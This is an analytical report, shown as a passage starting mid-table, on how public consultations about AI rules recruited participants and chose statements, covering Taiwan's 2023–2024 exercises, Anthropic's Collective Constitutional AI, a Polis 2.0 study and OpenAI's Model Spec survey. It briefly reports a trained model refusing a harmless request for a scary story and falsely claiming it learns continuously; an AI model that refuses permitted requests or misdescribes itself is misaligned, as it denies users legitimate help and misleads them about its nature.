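| Things made by people are more meaningful than things made by AI | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| AI will take the world from "post-truth" to "no truth" | 42% | 36% | 183 |
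| The government's use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

The 35% in the last row comes from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a Chinese draft of the report. The English version has 5%, but this is probably a misprint, because that version also lists the statement among the most divisive.

The statement about Photoshop shows how the Ideathon affected the agenda. Another statement proposed a separate award for works made with AI. The ministry had GPT-4 sort the 151 arguments by subject, and 28 fell into a cluster about art and creative work. A consultation advertised through a patients' association would probably have produced more statements about medical AI and none about Photoshop.

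A team from National Chengchi University then ran workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September. Most of the 95 participants had entered the Ideathon and volunteered to attend, and the organisers invited the rest as experts. Of all the participants, 61.1% were men, about 40% were aged 18 to 29, over 87% were under 50, and more than 60% worked in digital technology or design.

The organisers chose six topics from the Polis results, news and research, including intellectual property, education and the government's own use of AI. Each workshop opened with a short play in which an employee uses AI to enter a photo competition hours before the deadline. Participants then discussed AI's effects at tables with trained facilitators, and later proposed laws, programmes or competitions. Most groups in Taipei wanted disclosure of where AI systems' data came from. In Tainan, participants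 recommended compulsory marks on AI-generated work.

The ministry's report is inconsistent about whom the participants represented. It acknowledges that designers were overrepresented and that people who give up a day for such an event probably expect their views to matter. It adds that former Ideathon entrants suited one purpose of the workshops, revising the rules for the next competition. But it also describes the participants as representing the people, and their discussion as a sufficient basis for the legitimacy of national policy. A discussion among ninety-five people, most of them from two professions, isn't a sufficient basis for that legitimacy. The organisers suggested systematic sampling for future events that needed to represent society.

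### A constitution for TAIDE

Tang told the British team that the ministry had used the 2023 results to write a constitution for TAIDE, a language model for traditional Chinese. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began the project in April 2023 and released the model commercially a year later (Focus Taiwan, 2024). Tang said the constitution helped build reward models (scoring models used in training) that reflected Taiwanese cultural concerns.

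The constitution's contents are unclear. In one talk Tang described a single document from the whole exercise, but in another recalled that Taipei and Tainan had produced different constitutions. The ministry's report sets out recommendations for the government and industry, not principles for a chatbot. Someone would have had to turn a proposal such as compulsory marks on AI-generated work into an instruction that a model could follow, and the report doesn't explain how. Readers therefore can't trace a popular statement from the Polis vote to TAIDE's training.

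### 200,000 text messages

For the second exercise, the ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used deliberative polling, in which participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject with the help of briefing material and experts, and then answer the questionnaire again.

The ministry sent the invitations from 111, a number reserved for government messages. Liu (2024) writes in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that the 200,000 mobile numbers were randomly generated. Tang said about 170,000 of the messages arrived.

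| Stage | People | Share of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Received the message | About 170,000 | 100% |
| Sent a valid reply | 1,760 | 1.0% |
| Attended both sessions | 447 | 0.26% |
| Completed both questionnaires | 436 | 0.26% |

The second row is the best available measure of acceptance, because the organisers chose participants from the 1,760 people who replied. They don't report how many of those people they offered a place.

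According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers selected participants to match the population by sex, age and place of residence. They then weighted the answers by the same three characteristics to correct the remaining differences. Of the participants, 51.2% were men and 29.4% were 60 or over. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

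The organisers also wanted 53.6% of participants to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, matching the share among Taiwanese employees in 2021. The actual figure was 92.7% (404 of 436). Participants were also highly educated. Only 11.7% had no college degree, while 34.7% had a postgraduate one, which would be an unusually high share for any country. The weighting didn't cover computer use or education, so both imbalances remained in the results.

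Tang told the British team that the sampling was at least as rigorous as the most rigorous polls. Sending the message to random numbers supports part of that claim, since it gave people outside technology and activist networks a chance to hear about the event. But 99 out of 100 recipients did not reply, so the participants were still volunteers. In the Swiss exercise in Köniz, 12% of the people invited took part.

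The message's wording may also have influenced who replied. A user called ETT checked a copy on Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site. The message invited people to register for an online assembly on using AI to make information more reliable, so recipients knew the subject before deciding whether to reply. If people worried about AI fakes were twice as likely to reply as others, they would be overrepresented, like the supporters in the invented town, and balancing the sample by age, sex and region might not correct this.

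Some participants may not have received a message. The organisers planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals separately, by sending the same questionnaire link to digital and news companies or sharing it on social networks. ETT noted that the ministry's public event page also led to the form. Neither source shows how many people signed up through these routes, but people with digital jobs sent 573 of the 1,760 replies and made up 104 of the 436 participants. Tang's later account, in which "thousands volunteered" after the random messages, overstates the response and omits these other routes.

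### Opinions before and after the discussion

On 23 March 2024, participants joined video calls in groups of about ten. An automated moderator managed the speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. The groups had four questions to discuss:

1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
2. How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
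3. How should they use it to help users maintain information integrity?
4. How should they use it to raise standards?

The organisers had written several policy options for each question. Participants could read arguments for and against each option, and each group chose two questions to ask a panel of experts.

Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted scores of 6 or more as agreement. It published the later percentages and the changes, from which the earlier ones follow:

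| Proposal, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
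| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | About 86% | About 89% |
| Platforms should require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for most proposals was high at the start and fell slightly. Based on the first two rows, at least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that the government should. The organisers had asked people to weigh one against the other, but they could support both on the questionnaire, so the high percentages reveal little about which they preferred.

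By contrast, support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points in one afternoon. The ministry doesn't explain the fall. Participants may have heard, for example, that disclosure would help scammers avoid detection, but the published results don't show whether they did.

People also became more aware of AI's benefits and harms. Agreement that AI had a positive effect on daily life rose from 67.2% to 76.5%, and agreement that it had a negative effect from 16.1% to 34.9%. Trust in the ministry rose from 59.0% to 68.2%, but the ministry organised the event, which may have influenced the answers.

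Tang later gave a simpler version, in which 85% of the assembly agreed to a package of proposals and the other 15% could live with it. The ministry gives figures for separate proposals and reports no vote on a package. People who did not agree with a proposal could have been neutral or opposed.

### How the government used the results

On 17 April 2024 the ministry met Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies described how they identified or labelled AI-generated content, and Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit their models to the ministry's new AI evaluation centre, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

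Tang also told the British team that the assembly's three main suggestions had gone into a draft anti-fraud law already before parliament. The ministry was more cautious in its own report, stating only that the results correspond to the draft. The draft banned fraudulent advertisements on online platforms and required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. These measures fit what participants wanted, but the proposals listed in the report dealt with AI and information in general, not with advertising. Tang added that legislators already understood the problem because scammers had impersonated them too. The assembly may therefore have shown public support for action without being the source of the measures.

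### Why the ministry changed its method

Tang's main reason was that the two exercises belonged to different stages of policymaking. Polis worked best at the beginning, when there were too many possible opinions for the organisers to list in advance. In 2023 nobody knew what people thought about AI safety and openness. By March 2024 the ministry had chosen a problem and wanted to know which responses had support.

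Legislators had also been asking whether citizens trusted the ministry to hold companies such as Facebook and TikTok to account. Tang said a statistically representative group gave them more confidence in the answer.

The online platform also saved money. Tang put its price at a couple of thousand US dollars, and the ministry did not have to pay for venues or train tickets. Because the ministry did not need a human facilitator in every group, it could hold 44 discussions at once. Tang also thought that people who disagreed were less likely to have an explosive argument online.

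Tang accepted that holding the event only online could exclude people, but argued that the relevant public for misinformation on large platforms was internet users. This argument is reasonable for that subject, but it would be weaker for rules about AI in hospitals or welfare offices, which also affect people who are rarely online.

The random draw changed who judged the proposals in the second exercise, but volunteers from the previous year's Ideathon round had helped choose its subject. Tang said that false information was one of the main harms people had raised in that round.

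### What the comparison can show

| | Polis vote | Workshops | Online deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 403 | 95 | 447 |
| Main recruitment route | Open vote | Volunteers from the Ideathon | Random text messages |
| Men | Not reported | 61.1% | 51.2% |
| Under 40 | Not reported | About 65% | 34.3% |
| Topic | Generative AI | Generative AI, in six areas | Information integrity on large platforms |
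| Discussion | None | One day | One afternoon |
| Output | Votes on 126 statements | Recommendations | Ratings of prepared proposals |

The second exercise had a better balance of age and sex than the workshops. But the ministry changed the topic, the format and the amount of discussion along with the recruitment, so it is hard to tell how much self-selection contributed to the differences in results.

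The two sets of questions match most closely on labelling. In the open vote, 95% wanted sources labelled in AI-generated content. In the deliberation, 92.2% agreed at the start that users should label AI-generated content. Labelling may be popular however people are recruited, but the first proposal was about citing sources and the second about disclosing the use of AI.

Discussion could have a large effect. Support for disclosing algorithms fell by more than the 17-point error that self-selection caused in the invented town, and recruitment can't explain the fall, because the same people answered both times. To isolate the effect of recruitment, the ministry would have had to put the same Polis statements to open volunteers and to people who replied to the random messages, before either group discussed them.

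## Anthropic's vendor-recruited sample and the recruited exercises that followed

For Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, Anthropic and CIP held a Polis vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the statements with the highest group-aware consensus (GAC). They hired a survey company to find participants, whereas the Recursive Public had found volunteers through newsletters and professional networks. But they admitted only people who said they had recently talked and read about AI, so the participants still differed from the public in a way that could affect their votes.

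### A survey company instead of an open call

In their October 2023 post about the project, Huang and colleagues say they considered less formal ways of finding people, including social media advertisements, opinion articles, their own networks, and snowball sampling that would start from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They settled on a representative sample of US adults as a "reasonable and manageable first step".

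The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race because it had to rely on the company's tools for tracking demographics. The sample was not balanced by education or political affiliation either. It could therefore have contained too few Black Americans or people without a degree.

Anthropic wrote that it had sought a "roughly representative" sample, while CIP called the participants "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Quotas on four characteristics support Anthropic's wording better than CIP's.

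### The two screening questions

Before anyone could vote, they had to answer two multiple-choice questions:

- "What topics have you discussed with your friends/family in the last month?" The options were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, and none of these.
- "What news articles have you read in the last 4 months?" The options were generative AI or ChatGPT, food, the US economy, social media, music, and none of these.

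Huang and colleagues describe the test in their main text as having read about generative AI or discussed it, but they write in the appendix that they invited people who chose the AI answer to both questions. Their 2023 post agrees with the appendix, so the stricter version is probably correct.

They added the questions because pilot participants had submitted spam and confused text. One wrote "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and continued in the same way. That looks more like someone tapping the words a phone keyboard suggests than someone unfamiliar with AI. The screening questions would have removed most people who answer without reading. Someone picking one option at random each time would have had a one in five chance of passing the first question and a one in six chance of passing the second, or one in 30 of passing both.

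The questions also removed careful people who hadn't talked about ChatGPT that month. An attention check, such as telling people to choose a particular colour, could have caught the random clickers without excluding anyone else. But Huang and colleagues had tried other ways of explaining the subject to pilot participants and still had problems with the data, so some participants probably were confused.

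Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample too much, because the Pew Research Center had found that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. This is weak support, because having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier test to pass than having both discussed generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four months. Awareness may have grown between March and the vote, but the share of Americans who could pass both questions was probably well below 58%. They do not report how many people passed.

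The possible error depends on that share:

participants' support − population's support = share screened out × (support among people who pass − support among people screened out)

Suppose that a proposed rule has 80% support among people who would pass and 60% among people who would not. The participants would then show 80% support, but the true figure would depend on how many people pass:

| Share of adults who would pass | Support among all adults | Error |
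|---|---|---|
| 58% | 71.6% | 8.4 points |
| 40% | 68% | 12 points |
| 20% | 64% | 16 points |

The 20-point gap is invented, and the real gap would vary between statements. It might be close to zero for whether an AI should be respectful, but it could be large for whether an AI should give advice, since people who have never used a chatbot may find that idea much stranger than chatbot users do. Even if the 58% figure applied, two in five adults would have had no chance to vote.

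The quotas could not correct this error, because the team filled them with people who had passed the screening. The quotas may have made the error harder to notice. If few 70-year-olds had discussed ChatGPT with their families in 2023, those who had were unusual for their age, yet they stood in for everyone their age.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used a web page with instructions, answers to common questions and a modified version of Polis. The instructions explained that AI researchers would use the results to train a chatbot and wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing their own, a rule meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense.

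Huang and colleagues report that the 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, but those totals give an average of 38. An average of 34 would mean about 1,125 voters. The team removed some "invalid participants" after the vote, so the average may include people who aren't counted in the 1,002. If so, the team discarded about one voter in nine.

Either average is only slightly above the minimum, which suggests that many people stopped soon after reaching it and that few saw more than a small part of the final list. With 275 statements left after moderation, 34 to 38 votes per person would fill about 12% to 14% of the vote matrix. That is slightly below the 15.5% in the median PrefLib dataset, and in the range where GAC performed poorly when Blair and colleagues hid votes from complete ballots.

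The participants contributed 1,127 statements, an average of more than one each. In Gelauff's conversations, only 15.8% of participants wrote anything. Payment and a direct request for principles may have encouraged people to write, but moderators rejected about three-quarters of the statements, compared with a median of 30.1% in Gelauff's open-ended conversations.

CIP alone moderated the vote, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It rejected statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded, technically infeasible or about product features. It rewrote statements where it could, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

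The relevance rule also narrowed the subject. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They also rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. A list of principles for choosing between two chatbot responses could not have implemented either idea. But some participants evidently cared about who may use AI and whether it should report crimes. The published constitution includes principles on obeying the law and not helping anyone break it, but none on these two questions.

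### A cut-off set by the length of another document

Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. GAC scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The team had to choose the minimum score a statement needed to be included in the constitution.

Anthropic decided how many public statements to accept by matching the number of ideas in its existing constitution for Claude, which the team called the Standard constitution. This had 58 principles, but many contained several ideas and some repeated earlier ones, so the team counted distinct ideas and found 95. Two people independently broke the public statements into separate ideas and resolved their differences. The team then accepted the statements with the highest GAC scores until they also contained 95 ideas. The last statement accepted had a GAC of about 0.723.

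That score is equivalent to 85% agreement in each of the two groups. It came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not from a decision to require that much agreement. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, statements with less support would have passed. Huang and colleagues matched the number because they had not changed their training method and thought it more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point and that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

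The cut-off was also close to the median score, so small errors could have changed which statements passed. If all the recorded votes were on the 275 surviving statements, they averaged 139 votes each. Suppose a statement's 139 votes were split equally between the groups, and 85% of each group would agree if everyone voted. Chance differences in who saw the statement would then typically move its GAC by about 0.05 in either direction, enough to move it across the cut-off. Statements with fewer votes would vary more.

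The team then merged similar statements, which reduced the list to 75 principles. For example, one principle combines a statement against racist or sexist remarks, one against encouraging racism and one against discrimination. Participants never voted on the merged versions.

Merging similar statements also removed a possible measure of an idea's importance, the number of people who proposed it separately. Nine of the accepted statements dealt in some way with humans staying in charge of AI, but the team gave no extra weight to repeated ideas because it worried that people might repeat an idea simply because Polis had not shown them the earlier version. In their post, Huang and colleagues admit that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better and that they were unsure about their choice. They had kept the repetitions in Anthropic's own constitution, where the word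 "harmless" appears six times.

### What passed, what failed and who wrote it

Many of the 75 principles ask for ordinary good qualities, such as honesty, respect and clear answers. Others are more distinctive. The table shows some successful and unsuccessful statements, shortened where necessary:

| The AI should… | Written by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities | Participants | Passed |
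| Admit to flaws | Participants | Passed |
| Not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Organisers | Passed |
| Have emotion | Participants | Failed: low agreement overall |
| Be an ordained minister | Participants | Failed: low agreement overall |
| Not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion | Participants | Failed: low agreement overall |
| Put the collective good above individual preferences or rights | Organisers | Failed: groups disagreed |
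| Put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare | Organisers | Failed: groups disagreed |

Huang and colleagues give two statements, on opposite sides of the argument over collective and individual interests, as their examples of conflicting "public statements". Participants did disagree about them, but both were among the 21 seed statements the organisers had written.

Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because they were a small part of the final list and mainly the first few voters were likely to see them. But at least ten of the 21 seeds are recognisable among the constitution's 75 principles, some almost word for word, which suggests a larger effect. Participants might have proposed several of these ideas anyway. For instance, they independently wrote statements against racism and against harming users. They would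 have been less likely to think of "torture, slavery or cruelty", a phrase the organisers adapted from Anthropic's own constitution.

This also affects the finding that the two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's constitution, and six of those are recognisable in the public one. Anthropic gives two examples of public principles that resemble its own, and one of them, on human rights to freedom and equality, had been a seed. Part of the overlap therefore consists of ideas that Anthropic supplied and participants approved.

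Eight of the seeds were labelled as potentially controversial. They covered free speech, democracy, marginalised communities, historical injustices, non-Western perspectives, conspiracy theories and the opposed pair. Only the conspiracy theory seed has a clear counterpart in the constitution, in a broader principle against misinformation. Participants thus approved of treating everyone equally but did not reach the required agreement on correcting past injustices or on keeping diversity principles out of training. An AI developer would find little guidance on these disputes in the constitution.

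Some of the principles that passed conflict with each other. One favours the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while others favour the least harmful and least scary response. Huang and colleagues recognise that they left such trade-offs to the model and that settling them would need much more human input.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far each statement divided participants. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI development could "potentially transcend partisan divides". They did not compare how supporters of different parties voted, so their results cannot establish this. Low scores are also to be expected when so many of the statements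 are that an AI should be good, honest and kind.

### Careless, false and AI-written answers

A paid panel avoids one problem with an open link but introduces another. Survey companies advertise for people who want to earn money or rewards and usually pay them only if they qualify for a survey and finish it.

Paid participants have little reason to campaign for a particular AI rule, unlike the Uber supporters who may have rushed to vTaiwan's page in a single afternoon. But they do have a reason to hurry, to claim experience they don't have, and to copy text from a chatbot when a survey asks for an original idea. In both Anthropic's pilots and the British consultation on political campaigning, paid participants produced a lot of unusable text.

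Bad statements are easy to notice, but a careless vote looks the same as a considered one. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two opinion groups vote without reading. The table shows how this would affect two statements if the cut-off were 0.723:

| Agreement among careful voters in each group | GAC without careless votes | GAC if careless voters split evenly | GAC if careless voters always agree |
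|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.77, passes | 0.71, fails | 0.80, passes |
| 84% | 0.71, fails | 0.65, fails | 0.73, passes |

Random votes can therefore keep out a statement that careful participants support strongly enough, and automatic agreement can let in a statement that lacks enough support from them. A larger sample with the same proportion of careless voters would not help, and neither would quotas. Participants who give a false age also make the quotas less accurate.

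The opinion groups could make the problem worse. People who press "agree" 30 times in a row have voted alike, so Polis might put many of them in the same group. A small group of mostly careless voters could then have as much influence on GAC as a large group of careful voters.

AI-written answers are harder to detect than the nonsense in the pilots. A language model can answer screening questions consistently and write a sensible 140-character principle, which gives a moderator little to judge. The principle might also do well in the vote, since it would probably be clear and inoffensive. The 30-vote minimum slows down a person who cheats but would hardly slow down a program.

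The team screened participants, required them to cast 30 votes before writing statements, moderated every kind of unusable statement and removed invalid participants afterwards. These steps probably improved the data considerably, but Huang and colleagues do not estimate how many careless votes remained.

### The model trained on the public's principles

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the 75 principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's 58. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model Anthropic offered at the time.

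The Public and Standard models performed almost identically on a test of general knowledge and language (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics problems (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information. The reduction was especially large for disability and physical appearance, and the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result.

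Human raters also compared the models' responses and found little difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report scores of 22 for the Standard model and 0 for the Public one, a gap they call only just statistically significant. A gap of that size would mean that raters preferred the Standard model in about 53% of comparisons. In their earlier post, they had reported no significant difference.

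Training on Americans' principles did not make the model's opinions more like Americans'. On survey questions, both models' answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives', and the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to every political group's than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model declined to answer more often, in keeping with the principles on impartiality.

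Individual answers show how much the wording of a principle can matter. Two members of the team wrote prompts intended to bring out differences, so these examples are not typical:

- When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real. The Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.
- When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. Only the public constitution favours the response that is "least scary".
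- When someone asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that it learned continuously. The Standard model correctly explained that its abilities came from its initial training.

The last answer seems to follow from a principle that favours learning from mistakes. Participants may have wanted Anthropic to keep improving its chatbot, or the chatbot to accept corrections. They probably did not want it to misdescribe itself, and several of their other principles call for honesty. Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises show participants examples of a model's behaviour, so they can see what an abstract principle might lead to.

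### Whom the constitution speaks for

The team published anonymised demographic information about the participants but did not report how different groups voted. Huang and colleagues say they left this out to protect participants' privacy and to avoid suggesting that a few participants spoke for everyone of the same age or background.

These concerns are reasonable, but the missing comparison leaves important questions unanswered. Disabled participants may have supported the accessibility principle more strongly than others, or for different reasons. Older participants may have passed more often, as younger ones did in one group of the British consultation, which would have lowered the scores of statements they did not oppose. Huang and colleagues agree that a demographic analysis could be highly beneficial, particularly for checking whether the exercise adequately represented marginalised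 people.

They are cautious about speaking for the US public, and they also emphasise that the sample was small and that people elsewhere might choose different principles. This caution fits the evidence, because the result was a list of rules acceptable to about a thousand people who take online surveys and said they had recently discussed and read about generative AI. Nobody put the same statements to an open group, so the exercise can't show how much the recruitment method changed the list.

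### Americans' views on AI in Polis 2.0

A later study, *Understanding Americans' Views on AI* by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, did compare the opinion groups with participants' politics. More than 1,000 Americans used Polis 2.0, a newer version of the software, to vote on AI policy in general rather than rules for one chatbot.

The evidence comes from a set of slides, which give neither the date of the vote nor the name of the recruiting company. The researchers set quotas for gender, race and ethnicity, region, age, income, and whether people lived in cities, suburbs or the countryside. They note that the sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. The slides list 63% of participants as white, including Hispanic people, and 47% as non-white, a total of 110%. The researchers may have counted white Hispanic participants in both categories, but the slides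 do not say. This makes it hard to check the balance on race, the characteristic that Anthropic could not control in its own sample.

Participants cast 87,317 votes, an average of 77 each, about twice as many as in Anthropic's exercise. They also had far more statements to vote on, with about 150 seed statements and 1,000 written by participants. Moderators removed another 300 participant statements, or 23% of those submitted, a much smaller share than CIP removed.

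The longer list of statements offset the extra effort. Each person voted on about 7% of the statements, roughly half the share in Anthropic's exercise, and each statement received about 76 votes on average.

Polis placed 773 people in one group and 273 in the other. The average of 77 votes implies about 1,134 voters, so nearly 90 seem to have belonged to neither group. If votes were spread evenly, the smaller group cast only about 20 votes on a typical statement. Changing one of those from disagree to agree would raise the group's estimated agreement by four to five percentage points.

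The larger group had a higher proportion of Democrats and independents. Its members wanted many kinds of AI regulation and worried about what AI was already doing to people's humanity. Members of the smaller group were more often Republican, more optimistic about AI and somewhat more concerned about government overreach. Kroner Dale and colleagues report a 12.7% difference in Republican membership but do not specify whether they mean percentage points. In either case, the groups overlapped politically, so it would be wrong to call one Republican and the other Democratic.

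Both groups supported many of the same views, including that social media companies should clearly mark AI-made posts and that children should learn to think critically about AI before using it. Both also supported regulation to prevent misuse and protect privacy, although the smaller group was concerned about overreach. Disclosure was also popular in Taiwan's open vote and its randomly invited assembly, so it is less likely that any one recruitment method produced the result. However, the disclosure proposals differed, and the slides do not give percentages for these statements.

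The researchers also combined participants' statements into longer "consensus statements". The one on employment says that some people will lose their jobs to AI, that companies replacing workers should offer retraining or severance pay, and that office workers who don't learn to use AI will fall behind. Each part cites a numbered statement from the vote. A participant could agree with the part about severance and reject the part about office workers, so support for the separate statements doesn't prove that participants supported the whole text.

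### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI also recruited participants, but had them judge examples rather than vote on principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people and the resulting changes to the Model Spec.

The participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, so the other countries averaged fewer than 40 people each. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI does not name a recruiting company or describe any quotas. It acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias, and that the sample was small relative to the world's population.

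Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to express different opinions and produced the fourth with GPT-4o, one of its models.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model.

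| | Collective Constitutional AI | Polis 2.0 study | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Location | United States | United States | 19 countries |
| Main restriction | Had discussed and read about generative AI | None listed besides the quotas | Could read English |
| Task | Vote on and write statements | Vote on and write statements | Rank responses and explain why |
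| Typical amount of work | 34 to 38 votes | 77 votes | 5 to 20 prompts |
| Use of the results | Trained a research model | Described public opinion | Changed the Model Spec |

Ranking has an advantage over Polis because participants cannot approve of everything. They have to decide, for example, whether a frank answer is better than a cautious one. They also see what a rule would mean in practice, as Huang and colleagues had recommended. But OpenAI chose every prompt, so participants had no direct way to raise a subject it had not considered.

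People may also want different things when they judge examples and when they write principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, compared the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another with the values people wanted AI to follow in general. The reasons were mostly about whether answers were direct, correct and helpful. Tone, fairness and safety appeared much more often among the general values. This may be because existing models seldom produce dangerous responses in ordinary conversations, so people comparing responses have little reason to mention danger. OpenAI's prompts were deliberately contentious, which may have reduced this effect.

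Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution from both kinds of evidence. They used existing data instead of holding a vote. A language model turned people's comments into principles, and software grouped the principles by meaning. This method can include many more people, but the result still depends on who answered the original surveys.

At OpenAI, researchers and an AI model proposed changes based on the survey, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers also considered safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Still, the survey fed into a company's official rules more directly than the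 Recursive Public did.

### Who commented on Claude's 2026 constitution

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. It explains the company's intentions and reasons instead of giving short principles for choosing between responses. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic employees, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and acknowledges external reviewers.

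Anthropic chose those reviewers itself. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen, including two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the Harvard reviewers, said Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution in the legal sense of "flowing from the governed".

Anthropic also invited 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders to advise on Claude's moral and spiritual development, according to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics and attended a meeting in April, said Anthropic wanted comments on the constitution from different traditions. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, warned that religious language can also help AI companies attract attention and investment.

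Invited reviewers can notice problems that a large sample misses. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, recalls someone pointing out that Claude avoids mentioning religion when people talk about grief. She says many religious people would find it helpful if Claude acknowledged that their tradition might matter to them. The 75 principles from the 2023 vote mention religion only once, in a list of differences between people that an AI should accept.

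But reviewers a company selects cannot show how many people share their concerns, and they cannot require changes. Askell hopes to include the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, then people in other countries, and is sure that Anthropic is missing something. The legal article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to the arrangement itself, arguing that under the constitution "Anthropic decides". It adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. On this view, wider consultation would improve the advice Anthropic receives without changing who has authority over Claude.

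## How missing people change which statements pass

The consultations differed in how they found participants, what stood in the way of taking part and how the organisers picked out popular statements:

| Exercise | Recruitment | People | Main hurdle | Groups found | Known about participants | How organisers used or chose statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Open link, Facebook advertisements, stakeholder networks | About 1,700 | Hearing about it | 2 | No personal details | Took points of agreement to stakeholder meetings |
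| Recursive Public, international cohort, 2023 | Newsletters, social media, professional contacts | 528 | English | No distinct groups | Country, sex, age, sector | At least 70% agreement |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, Polis vote, 2023 | Open vote through the Ideathon | 403 | Hearing about it | 260 people placed in groups | No ages or occupations | Used results to help choose workshop topics |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, online deliberation, 2024 | Mainly random text messages | 447 | Replying and attending | Did not use Polis | Sex, age, residence, education, computer use | Reported the share who rated each proposal 6 or more out of 10 |
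| vTaiwan on AI regulation, 2024 | Open vote | 104 | Hearing about it | 5 | No demographic data | Took the most divisive statements to a workshop |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Survey company | 1,002 | Had discussed and read about generative AI | 2 | Age, gender, income, region | Group-aware consensus of about 0.723 or more |
| Polis 2.0 study | Survey company | More than 1,000 | Fitting the quotas | 2 | Age, gender, race, region, income, party | Reported views that both groups supported |

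No two of these exercises differ only in recruitment, and none put the same statements about AI to both open volunteers and a recruited sample, so their results can't show directly how much the choice of participants mattered. We can still calculate how a statement's score changes when particular people stay away. Anthropic's exercise has the clearest rule to test. It ranked statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups, and accepted those that scored about 0.723 or more.

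### A constructed example

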